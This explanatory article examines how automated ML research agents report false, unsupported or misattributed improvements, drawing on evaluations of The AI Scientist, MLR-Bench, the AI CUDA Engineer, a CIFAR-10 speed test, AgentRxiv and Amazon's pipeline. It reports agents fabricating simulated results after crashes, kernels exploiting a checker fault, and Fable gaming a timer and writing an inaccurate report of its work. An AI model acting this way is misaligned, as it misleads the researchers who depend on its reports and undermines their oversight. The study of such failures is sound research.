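# Misattributed and unsupported improvement claims in reports by automated machine-learning research agents

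## What does an agent's improvement claim assert, and how can it fail?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes a change to a machine-learning method, edits the code, runs experiments and reports the result with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that chooses its own next action in at least one stage of the research, from finding an idea to writing the paper. This excludes a language model that a scientist prompts at every turn.

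An agent's report usually contains an improvement claim, which is a statement that a new method scores better than a baseline, the existing method or starting system it is compared with. Most often, the claim also includes a specific change as the cause, as in "The new loss function raises accuracy from 71.0 to 73.0." (A loss function is the formula for a model's error, which training tries to reduce.) Human researchers often make such claims too, and get some of them wrong. Agents make many more of them, and often nobody watched the experiments.

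OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much work research agents now do alone, based on its own agents and its own researchers' tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. It also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to capability alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam adjusts the same data and estimates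 that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

On either reading, agents do a good deal of research unattended and often fail at it. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* mentions assignments that appear complete but contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. A wrong improvement claim is this kind of mistake, because the code ran, the score went up and the report reads well.

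### The agent's loop

This way of working is commonly called "autoresearch", which Ji and Ding (2026) describe in *Rehearse* as proposing changes to machine-learning code, running full training jobs and keeping the changes that improve the metric. Autoresearch is also the name of a small public program by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) presents that program as the minimal pattern: an agent modifies training code, runs an experiment of fixed length, evaluates it, keeps or discards the change and records the outcome, repeating the process overnight if needed.

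*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents a larger version in enough detail to follow each step. In one of the three tasks, the agents had to train a small language model within a fixed time budget and raise its score on the CORE benchmark.

1. The agent reads a log of earlier trials, with their code changes, scores and crashes, and proposes a hypothesis about what would help.
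2. It edits the training code to put the hypothesis into practice.
3. It submits the edited program, and a training job runs.
4. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, measures the score and checks that the run stayed within the rules. Without this separation an agent could raise its score by printing a higher number.
5. If the score beats the current best, the change stays and later proposals build on it. If it doesn't, the change goes, but its record remains in the log.
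6. At some point the agent, or another one, writes up what happened.

Ning and colleagues deliberately published the log of trials instead of a write-up. Other systems write a full manuscript, including The AI Scientist from Sakana AI, the first widely known system of this kind.

Most trials produce no improvement. Across the three tasks, Ning and colleagues' agents submitted 1,197 trials and kept 45. Another 592 ran properly without improving anything, and the rest crashed, ran over budget or broke some other limit. The success rate can also fall as a search goes on. In the public logs of another system, AutoSOTA, Ji and Ding found that 70% of modifications helped in the first two rounds and 43% from the sixth round onward. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell that it was selected from many trials, and this selection pushes scores upward even when the methods are no better.

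The loop also doesn't need to find out why a score rose, because it decides whether to keep a change by the score alone. Older automated methods didn't need to either, but this did less harm. As Ding and colleagues point out, earlier tools for automatic model selection searched a constrained space of options against a criterion that a machine could check, and they output little more than the winning option and its score. An agent that rewrites whole programs may change several things in one edit, then give a reason for the improvement in its write-up that no part of the loop has tested.

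### Three assertions in one sentence

An agent that writes "The new loss function raises accuracy from 71.0 to 73.0" is claiming that the 73.0 came from the run the report describes, that the new method beats the baseline by more than chance, and that the loss function caused the difference. Evidence for one of these claims gives very little support to the others.

The evidence for a number's origin is its provenance, the recorded link from the reported number to the code, settings and run that produced it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reduce the matter to one question, "which run produced it?" Finding 73.0 somewhere in the agent's files doesn't answer that, because hundreds of runs produce thousands of numbers, and some will match by chance. Released code doesn't answer it either, because an outsider with only the code can produce a new number, but it may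 not resemble the reported one. Among the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

A method can beat its baseline by chance, because the score changes with the seed even when the method stays the same. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. Evidence of a gain therefore requires several runs of both the method and the baseline, enough to show how much scores vary between seeds. It then requires a confirmation run, which is made with new seeds or unseen data after the method is chosen and is used only to test the claim.

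One system for aerospace control problems has this built in. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs a fixed baseline over several seeds to get its average score, μ₀, and its spread, σ. It ranks the candidates from the search, re-runs the top few on seeds that played no part in the search, and takes their new average, μ. Where a higher score is better, a candidate passes only if

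(μ − μ₀) / σ ≥ 2,

that is, if the gain is at least twice the baseline's seed-to-seed spread. (It must also satisfy the safety constraints on every one of the fresh seeds.) The rule is strict about luck. It has nothing to say about whether the baseline had a fair chance, with the same tuning effort, data and computing time as its rival, and a comparison needs that too.

*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of published papers, treats a result's origin and the role of chance as separate grading criteria. The top score of 10 requires the right experiment, clean provenance and, where the metric varies at random, a fixed seed or an average over runs. An agent that meets every other condition but reports a single unseeded run gets a 9, even if its result matches the target.

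The standard evidence for the cause of an improvement is an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component at a time to measure what it contributes. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems on everyday research chores, includes an example in a draft table. A baseline scores 61.2; with module A added it scores 66.2, with A and B 67.2, and with A, B and C 67.7. A therefore contributes 5.0 points, B 1.0 and C 0.5. But the table has no row for B alone or C alone, so the last two figures hold only for a system that already contains A. Another task in the set requires the AI system to work out from 150 experiment logs which ablations are missing and whether someone omitted them to make the result look better.

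In Ning and colleagues' language-model task, the cause of a gain is hard to identify even though nobody did anything wrong. The CORE score rose 38.7%, from 0.1618 to 0.2244. In the sequence of trials that the paper highlights, one agent found that a component called attention was running on slow code and switched it to a faster path. This freed time within the fixed budget, later proposals used that time to train on more data, and the score rose. In a sense the attention change improved the model, by making time for the extra data. A run with the faster code and the original amount of data would separate the two effects. The starting score came from one calibrated run, which gives no measure of how much scores vary between seeds. That probably matters little for a gain this large. It would matter a great deal for the 4.59% cut in training time on the paper's image-recognition task, but the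 protocol for the starting recipe there used ten seeds.

### Four kinds of failure

If no run ever gave 73.0, the agent's report is a fabrication, meaning that it gives a figure that was never produced or describes an experiment that was never run. If 73.0 is in the agent's logs but the report gives it for the wrong experiment, metric or run, the number is misattributed. For example, 73.0 might be the score of a different model, or accuracy on the validation data the agent used for tuning, which the report presents as test accuracy.

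The other two failures can occur even when every figure is correct. An unsupported gain is a claimed improvement that the agent's evidence does not establish, though it may be real. For example, the agent may have run each method only once, when scores vary between runs by more than the gap between the methods. A misattributed gain is a real improvement credited to a change that caused only part of it or none of it.

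People tend to call all of these failures fabrication, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues object that the term points to the wrong remedy. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from agent-written papers and found that roughly four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the agent's files but belonged to something else. A check for invented figures would miss most of these errors. Their term "misattribution" covers only numbers, however. A gain can be credited to the wrong cause even when every figure comes from the right run, and tracing the figures will not expose that error. None of the four labels, including fabrication, establishes whether the agent meant to mislead.

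### An invented example

In a made-up example, an agent reports that its new loss function raises accuracy from 71.0 to 73.0, a gain of 2.0 points. Longer training actually contributed 0.9 points of that gain, a selected seed 0.6, an undertuned baseline 0.3 and the loss function 0.2.

Suppose an agent tried several learning rates (the setting for how large a step the model takes at each update) for its new method but left the baseline at its default. While debugging, it also increased the new method's training steps and never changed them back. It then ran the finished method on ten seeds and reported the best result. If scores across seeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, the best of ten runs will typically score about 0.6 above the average by luck alone.

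| System in the invented example | Accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline as the agent ran it, average over seeds | 71.0 | |
| Baseline with proper tuning | 71.3 | +0.3 |
| The same, trained as long as the new method | 72.2 | +0.9 |
| The same, with the new loss function | 72.4 | +0.2 |
| New method, best of ten seeds, as reported | 73.0 | +0.6 |

A provenance check finds no fabrication or misattributed number, because the 73.0 is in the log next to the run that produced it. But the new method averages 72.4 in a confirmation run on fresh seeds, and the baseline rises to 71.3 when properly tuned. The true improvement is therefore 1.1 points, which makes the claimed gain of 2.0 an unsupported gain. The agent also credited the whole improvement to the loss function, which contributed only 0.2 points, so the remaining 0.9 is a misattributed gain.

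This claim would have passed the aerospace system's two-sigma rule, because the fresh-seed average of 72.4 is 3.5 standard deviations above the agent's own baseline average of 71.0. The rule would have removed the effect of the lucky seed but not of the weak baseline or the longer training, because neither is a matter of chance. Only the run that the agent skipped, a tuned baseline with the old loss function and the longer training, shows how little the new loss function adds.

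Even that run would have to be repeated with many seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes about 32 seeds on each side of the comparison for a difference of 0.2 to be two standard errors from zero. The example also assumes that the four effects add up. In real systems they often interact, as when a new loss function helps only if training is short. When effects interact, the share of the improvement that belongs to each change depends on the order in which the changes are added.

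## What did the first independent checks of AI Scientist systems find?

Finding out how often real improvement claims fail requires running an agent and comparing its paper with its code and logs. Outsiders began doing this in early 2025 with The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI had released in August 2024. When Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) introduced their own system, CodeScientist, they pointed out that evaluators of such systems had mostly judged the finished papers like conference submissions and looked little at the code.

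The agents in these early checks ran on GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the failure rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Later agents, such as those of Ning and colleagues, run hundreds of trials under a separate scorer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found more misattributed numbers than invented ones in agents' papers.

### From code template to paper

A person gives the AI Scientist a template containing a small working program that trains a baseline model, a script that plots the results, and an empty conference paper. A language model then proposes ideas, each with a plan for an experiment and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *The AI Scientist*, 2024). The system searches a database of scientific papers and drops ideas that look too similar to published work.

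For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider plans a list of experiments, edits the template and runs it. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can retry up to four times. After a successful run, Aider writes notes on the result in the style of a lab journal and plans the next experiment. This continues for up to five rounds.

Aider writes the paper from those notes, filling in the empty template section by section. It is instructed to use only real results from the notes and figures. The system then looks for references, trims repetition and fixes formatting errors. An automated reviewer built on GPT-4o then grades the paper by the guidelines of a large machine-learning conference. The reviewer reads only the paper, so no separate step tests whether the code does what the idea describes or whether the text matches the logs.

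Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist as "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery" and said each paper cost about $15 to produce. Lu and colleagues reported that an automated reviewer scored some of the papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference. They judged the system to be at about the level of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not be able to explain why it worked.

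Their detailed figures are more modest. With GPT-4o, the system started from 154 ideas across three templates. Of these, 136 passed the novelty check, 69 completed their experiments and 45 became finished papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 83 finished papers from the same number of ideas.

Lu and colleagues also listed ways a finished paper could be wrong. The system may implement an idea incorrectly, which is hard to notice. It often compares methods that differ in size or computing time. If it changes the metric, it sometimes compares the new figure with the baseline's old one. An early version of the writing prompt always asked for an ablation study, and when the system had not run one, it sometimes invented the whole table. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. They also doubted the system's explanation for its gain in the diffusion-model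 paper they showcased. They advised treating the system's papers as hints for people to follow up, and not taking them "at face value".

### The evaluation at Siegen

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, carried out what they believed was the first comprehensive independent test of the system. They asked the AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, to make a recommender system more energy-efficient. The recommender used FunkSVD, a simple method that represents each user and each film as a short list of numbers learned from past ratings. The data came from MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 film ratings. The measure of error was RMSE (root-mean-square error), which is roughly the typical gap between a predicted rating and the real one.

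The system requires seed ideas, so Beel and colleagues supplied two, and it generated ten more. It labelled all 12 as novel, including micro-batching, a familiar technique in which a model learns from a small group of examples at a time.

Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because Aider could not fix its own coding errors, often cycling through flawed versions of the same program. All five were among the system's own 10 ideas, while both seed ideas ran. With only 12 attempts, the failure rate is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval about 19% to 68%). It fits the makers' own figures, in which about half of the ideas that passed the novelty check with GPT-4o never completed their experiments. If the project stops there, a crash is one of the less harmful failures where false improvement claims are the concern.

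The experiments that ran changed the 6,260-character template very little. The first iteration added 529 characters on average, or about 8%, and the next four added 118, 83, 66 and 21. Beel and colleagues give 8% in their abstract as the average for every iteration, but it holds only for the first. In four of the seven working experiments, the program's length hardly changed after the first iteration.

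Beel and colleagues interpret this as limited adaptability. Character counts are a weak measure of adaptability because they record only the net change. If Aider replaces one setting with another of the same length, the recorded change is zero. Short edits aren't necessarily a fault either, since one changed line is easier to test than a hundred. But a new component takes some code to write, so the later rounds can't have added many new methods.

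All seven working experiments produced a manuscript, and four of the manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, for both settings and performance scores. Beel and colleagues do not distinguish fabricated numbers from misattributed or miscopied ones. None of the manuscripts gave confidence intervals or significance tests. Some had more visible defects, such as a section containing only the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

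In one manuscript, the system wrote that it had developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a lower RMSE and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use rose. The time difference is less than 1%, and runs of the same program can easily vary by that much. Running each version ten times would have taken about 40 minutes and shown whether the one-second difference was real.

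Beel and colleagues also object that an algorithm optimised for energy should not be expected to predict better. This objection is weaker, because some changes can help with both. Stopping training early, for example, saves time and can also reduce error on new data by keeping the model from fitting quirks in its training data. An improvement in both energy use and accuracy is therefore possible, but the system's evidence did not establish one.

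### The cross-validation experiment

The clearest failure concerned one of the seed ideas. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on data it has not seen. In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k equal parts and trains the model k times, each time holding out a different part for testing, then averages the k test scores to get the estimate. More folds take more computing time because each needs its own training run.

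E-fold cross-validation replaces the fixed number of folds, k, with a number e, which should be as small as possible while keeping the estimate reliable. Beel and Baumgart had worked on this method, so they knew what a valid test would look like.

The AI Scientist planned to test e-fold cross-validation with e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but by mistake it kept e at 2 throughout. It also did not rerun the k-fold baseline. Its results still made e-fold look better than k-fold.

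The experiment was meant to find out how many folds are enough, so the system had to observe how the estimate and the amount of computation change as e changes. It couldn't tell from runs at e = 2 alone whether three folds would have given a steadier estimate or whether five would have wasted computation. Any differences among those runs came from something other than e, such as the random split of the data.

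The comparison with k-fold has a separate problem, because an earlier baseline run may have used a different split, a different seed or an older version of the code. Any of these could explain a gap between the two methods, and only a new k-fold run under the same conditions would rule them out.

Even if the system had fixed both mistakes, it would still be wrong to conclude that "E-fold performs better", because cross-validation measures a model and does not improve it. In a hypothetical case, five folds give errors of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, so the five-fold estimate is 0.95. Stopping after the first two folds gives a lower estimate, 0.935, but the model is the same and has only been measured less completely. The supported conclusion would be that stopping early avoided three of the five training runs and changed the estimate by 0.015.

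For this reason, Beel and colleagues call the reported advantage an impossible outcome. At best, e-fold cross-validation gives a comparable estimate for less energy. The claimed gain was therefore unsupported. Checking the system's figures against the logs would not have exposed the error, because the system did run e-fold cross-validation at e = 2. Finding it required comparing the code with the plan and knowing what cross-validation is for.

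Beel and colleagues conclude from cases like this that The AI Scientist cannot critically assess its own results. The evidence shows that it failed to do so here, but they acknowledge that they used one dataset, one template and one research topic. They also tested a single language model.

### A student replication

In July 2025 Papoyan, a student at Siegen, repeated the evaluation. *AI Scientist in Practice* describes eight full pipelines, each meant to go from an idea to a finished manuscript, with the same version of GPT-4o, the same film ratings and the same research goal. Papoyan did the work for a machine-learning course taught by Beel and a colleague, so it is not fully independent of the evaluation it replicates.

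Three of the eight pipelines (38%) failed because of programming or execution errors. This is close to the earlier 42%, but with so few attempts it is hard to rule out rates of 20% or 60%. The novelty check did no better than before. The system labelled four of the five ideas as new, but by Papoyan's informal assessment all five were already known. None of the five finished papers had error bars or repeated runs with different seeds.

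The two evaluations disagree less about code edits than they seem to. Papoyan found changes of 0% to 0.3% per iteration and contrasted them with the 8% reported by Beel and colleagues. But that 8% applies only to the first iteration, and the last iteration in the same study also came to about 0.3%. The studies used different measures too. Papoyan set out to measure the share of characters that changed, whereas Beel and colleagues measured the net growth of the file.

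Beel and colleagues found wrong numbers in four of seven manuscripts, while Papoyan describes none in five. But Papoyan checked whether the figures in each abstract matched the paper's own tables, so false numbers in a table would pass if the abstract repeated them.

Papoyan also describes several gains that may be real. In one paper, the system chose the model's starting values by a standard matrix calculation instead of at random, and the error fell notably. In another, a more flexible rule for when to stop training saved time and lowered the error. These are known techniques, so the gains are plausible, but neither the system nor Papoyan, who cites the cost, did the repeated runs needed to distinguish them from chance.

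### The 80% figure from MLR-Bench

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested agents more broadly in *MLR-Bench*, using 201 tasks from workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading machine-learning conferences. Each task gives the agent a workshop's description of its subject, and the agent has to find an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and produce a paper. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that coding agents frequently produce "fabricated or invalidated experimental results", for example in 80% of cases.

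The 80% figure refers to eight of ten tasks, not to all 201. Because experiments are slow, Chen and colleagues hand-picked ten tasks that seemed suitable, all from ICLR 2025 workshops and most on trustworthy AI. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%, and even that assumes the ten tasks were drawn at random.

An automated judge made up of two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inspected the work. The models grade each project against written criteria and can read its code and execution logs. The judge concluded that the reported results in eight tasks rested on synthesized or placeholder data instead of an actual experiment. This figure counts whole projects, not the share of false numbers in them or the share of claimed improvements that would disappear in a proper experiment.

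Chen and colleagues traced one case through the agent's logs. When the experiment would not run, the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure, and the paper presented them as findings. A human reviewer became suspicious because the R² scores (a measure of how closely predictions fit the data) looked unrealistic, and the automated judge found the simulation in the code. In another paper, a reviewer noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5.

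According to Chen and colleagues, this often happens after a crash or when a software package is missing. Such failures had seemed fairly harmless in the Siegen evaluation, where the AI Scientist gave up on five ideas and wrote no papers about them. Claude Code, however, was free to write a different program that would run, and that program produced the figures.

The agent did this even though its prompt prohibited synthetic results and fake data. But the prompt also required scripts that run without errors, non-empty figures, and tables comparing the new method with the baselines, and it included no instructions for an experiment that could not be completed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to prioritise complete-looking output. They didn't test this, and the prompt's requirements may explain part of the behaviour. Running the same tasks with explicit permission to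 report failure would help separate the two explanations.

Simulated results also pass a simple provenance check, because the number is in the agent's files and a recorded run produced it. The result is still a fabrication, since the paper describes an experiment that never took place. A checker has to open the script behind the number to discover this.

The reliability of the 80% figure depends on the automated judge. Ten experienced conference reviewers also graded the papers, with two reviewers per paper. Their average soundness score was 4.42 out of 10, compared with the judge's 3.73, and the differences between the judge and a human were not significantly larger than those between two humans. These results support the judge's scores more than its eight findings, because Chen and colleagues do not report how many of those findings a person confirmed.

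The judge's two models also sometimes gave very different scores, and they ranked two of the systems in opposite order on soundness. Gemini's average soundness score was 2.0 for papers from Chen and colleagues' own agent with o4-mini and 5.0 for papers from the second version of The AI Scientist. Claude's averages were 5.6 and 2.4.

A separate analysis in the same work did include human checking. Chen and colleagues compared their own agent with the second version of The AI Scientist. One of that system's manuscripts scored high enough to pass peer review at a workshop (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The two judge models searched the papers for faked results, methods that a paper described but the code lacked, false citations, and mathematical errors. Human annotators then examined the evidence for each finding.

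Faked results and missing methods each appeared in more than half of the ten tasks for both systems, and in almost all the papers from The AI Scientist's second version. (That system used o4-mini and had one attempt at each task.) The annotators saw only what the models had flagged, so they could reject false alarms but were unlikely to find errors that both models had missed. Missing methods matter particularly for improvement claims because if a paper attributes its gain to reinforcement learning and the code contains none, the attribution is wrong even if the gain is real.

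### Cost and speed

The evaluators were much more favourable about price and time. Beel and colleagues paid OpenAI $42 for all the experiments and seven manuscripts, or $6 per manuscript. They spent 25 hours on the work, about 3.5 per manuscript, including 15 hours writing the template but not counting five hours for installation. They estimate that a paper of similar quality would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, which makes the system roughly 3 to 11 times faster. The human times are guesses, but the system would still be faster if they were somewhat too high.

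Papoyan paid around €9 per paper, and each pipeline took about three hours to run. Chen and colleagues' agent cost between $1.15 and $2.40 per paper, depending on the language model. Beel and colleagues call The AI Scientist a significant leap in research automation, even though they compare its papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry. They regard its faults as technical hurdles that later systems will probably overcome.

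If only the three Siegen manuscripts without reported numerical errors count as usable, the average price per manuscript rises to $14 and the average labour to more than eight hours. None of the three reports a confidence interval for its gain.

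## When is the reported gain a product of a bug or a faulty measurement?

The AI Scientist's crashed experiments at Siegen produced no score, so they led to no claim. A bug that raises the score does more harm, because the agent's loop keeps whatever scores higher, even when the increase comes from a mistake in the scoring program.

Programs that trigger a fault in the scorer also tend to be selected, because they can score far higher than correct programs. A skilled rewrite might make a program 1.5 times faster, while a program that skips the computation can appear 100 times faster. Even a rare fault can therefore account for many of the best results. One search described below generated 30,615 programs for 250 tasks, or about 122 per task. If, for illustration, one program in 1,000 triggered a fault that hid a wrong answer, about 29 of the 250 tasks, more than a tenth, would have at least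 one such program, and it would probably be recorded as the fastest for its task.

Repeating the run on new seeds doesn't help much in detecting a bug, because the bug gives the same false gain every time. That gain would easily pass a test like the aerospace system's two-sigma rule.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced an agent that writes kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Sakana claimed that the agent's kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than the ones most researchers use, which come with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

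*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which language models translate a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel and then propose variants, four at a time. An evaluation program runs each variant, compares its output with PyTorch's and times the ones that match. The speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's time. The models then receive up to five kernels that passed the comparison, sorted from slowest to fastest, and generate new variants intended to be faster. A wrong kernel that passes the comparison can therefore become an example for later ones.

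The agent worked on KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. It matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52x on those tasks. The paper claims speed-ups of 50x or more for a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix and some fused 3D convolutions (several steps of an image-processing network combined in one kernel).

A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested some of the kernels and found that the agent had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the engineering site Hackster, reports that outside analysis failed to verify the speed-ups. By 24 February, four days after the paper's date, Sakana had published a statement admitting the problem.

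That statement says the exploit occurred in "a number of cases", while the revised paper says "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage is a concern when a search keeps only the fastest kernels. Lange and colleagues credit @main_horse with discovering the exploit and write that they have since made the evaluation code more robust. The revised abstract still includes the speed-ups of 50 or more.

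The first corrected estimate was much lower. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a one-line summary of a Nikkei Asia article, quotes Ha as saying that preliminary results would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That means kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch's. The figure is preliminary and second-hand, but it fits the paper's median of 1.52. A few wildly wrong results barely change a median, so the paper's may have been roughly right even though the headline claim was false.

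### The stricter benchmark

Sakana's researchers published a fuller correction in September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the agent on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50x and 120x.

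Their lists of contaminated tasks contain 88 of the 200. They excluded tasks whose outputs were so close to zero that rounding error could hide a wrong answer, and tasks whose output hardly changed when the input did. Most of the listed tasks are there because a language model judged that their PyTorch version did needless work.

The two printed examples show that "contaminated" covers different problems. In the first, a fused 3D convolution, the correct output is the same for every input, so a kernel can pass by returning a constant. The kernel appeared to be 124 times faster than PyTorch. In the second, the PyTorch code multiplies by a diagonal matrix inefficiently, and the agent's kernel is 51 times faster because it avoids the wasted work. Its answer is correct and the time saved is real, but any competent programmer could have saved most of that time in PyTorch. The February paper had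 singled out the same two kinds of operation for its largest gains.

Cheating therefore accounts for only part of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49. Another part comes from weak baselines, and some of the excluded kernels may be good. The remaining 112 tasks could still contain faults that the filters missed, since KernelBench tested each kernel on only one input configuration.

KernelBench's tests have also changed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common forms of reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Some submissions contain a new kernel but never run it, and call a simpler or existing routine instead. Others compute nothing and pass because the checker finds a correct answer left over in memory. If a submission of the first kind were faster, crediting the new kernel would misattribute the gain, because that kernel never ran.

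The September benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel under several starting conditions and input sizes and times it in more than one way. Some gains remained under these tests. The agent's kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch on the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, and gained less on the backward pass used in training. On input sizes not used in the search, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, but the kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

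Lange and colleagues also added language models that screen kernels for errors before any hardware test. With tuning sets of only 30 kernels each, these were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on numerical errors. That is accurate enough to help discard bad kernels without a hardware test, but far too inaccurate to confirm that the winning kernel is correct. If a search submits enough wrong kernels, some will pass a checker that is wrong a quarter of the time.

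### The CIFAR-10 speed experiment

An experiment in July 2026 measured the same problem with much stronger models. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as quickly as possible on one A100 GPU. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) and no internet access.

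Fable started from the record solution, which takes 1.98 seconds. Opus and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on that, so they started from an older solution that takes 2.59 seconds. The harness, the program that ran and timed their submissions, recorded gains of 22.0% for Fable, 22.9% for Opus and 23.4% for GPT-5.5.

The researchers then inspected Fable's best solution, removed the changes that only affected the measurement, and ran what was left 200 times. It took 1.828 seconds against 1.978 for the record, a real gain of 7.6%. Fable's best solution looks different depending on what the clock covers:

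| How Fable's best solution is timed | Seconds | Gain over the 1.978-second record |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation counted | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| Preparation left off the clock | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| The faster machines selected as well | 1.726 | 12.7% |

Most of the false gain in this solution came from doing some of the work, such as preparing the training images, before the timer started. The record solution does that work during the timed run. Fable also resubmitted solutions to try to get a faster machine, and it added an untimed pause to let the GPU cool down, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

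None of this fully explains the gap between 7.6% and 22.0%. The harness figure seems to be an average over Fable's five runs rather than the result of its best solution, and the harness also gave slower times than the final measurements for the same code. One of the other runs used a second GPU in a single-GPU contest and ended with a recorded time of 1.14 seconds. The two percentages therefore don't show that about a third of every Fable gain is real.

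The surviving gain came mainly from progressive resizing. Fable trained first on images shrunk from 32×32 pixels to 24×24, then on 28×28, and finally at full size. Small images carry less information, so training needs slightly more passes through the data, but the early steps are so much faster that the total time falls. The technique is common in speed contests on larger image sets, but none of the public CIFAR-10 record solutions had used it. Four of Fable's five runs included some form of it. The best solution also contained other legitimate changes, so resizing alone may not account for the full 7.6%.

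Opus and GPT-5.5 both considered progressive resizing but never tried it. Opus wrongly believed that the known solutions already used it. Most of both models' recorded gains required no cheating and came from shortening the training schedule, which the researchers had deliberately lengthened so that the starting solution would reliably reach 94%.

Fable's written account was also unreliable. In one run, Fable never found progressive resizing, yet its final report claimed an improvement from about 12 seconds to 1.88. The starting solution had scored about 2.17 seconds, and the 12-second figure appears nowhere else in the transcript. The report also credited Fable with several components that were already in the code it had been given. Fable contributed about zero speedup in that run, apart from its search for a fast machine.

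### Repairs that remove the experiment

AgentRxiv, released in March 2025, is an archive where automated laboratories share papers. Its developers used it to look for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini to solve mathematics problems. The system had a more serious problem than a timing fault, which at least leaves a real program to inspect.

Each laboratory had a module that repaired code after a crash. The module often made whatever change would clear the error, sometimes replacing the core of the method with a placeholder. In other cases, the module or another part of the system wrote code that printed realistic-looking progress and accuracy figures without running an experiment, and some of those figures were generated from random numbers.

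The output log is useless as evidence in such a case because the false code produces it. Like the simulated results in MLR-Bench, this is fabrication, even if the module wrote the code only to clear an error message.

A milder version of this problem is harder to spot. Some of the laboratories' methods depended on temperature, a setting that controls how varied a language model's answers are, but certain models don't let users change it. The repair step removed the setting so that the code would run, and the paper still described the method as if the setting had worked. The accuracy figure in such a paper could be correct, but it would be for a different method than the one described.

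AgentRxiv reported each accuracy figure only after people had checked the code and output behind it. In the checked results, the best method from a single laboratory raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2% on the benchmark used in the search. It also raised accuracy on three other benchmarks, for example from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of reasoning. A fault in one scorer would not normally affect three other tests, so this is good evidence that the improvement was not just the product of a bug.

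### Fourteen bugs at Amazon

Checking every experiment by hand is slow, so some developers have another agent do it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments in Amazon's book-recommendation pipeline. In the one of its two systems that used more compute, each training run took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. One agent wrote the training code, and a second, the Code Fixer, reviewed and rewrote it before it ran.

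The first time they used it, the Code Fixer corrected 14 latent bugs in a single pass:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Poor management of GPU memory | 4 |
| Wrong set-up for running on several GPUs | 3 |
| Needless recomputation, or layers that do nothing | 3 |
| Faults in loading or sampling data across GPUs | 2 |
| Errors in the evaluation loop or in combining metrics | 2 |

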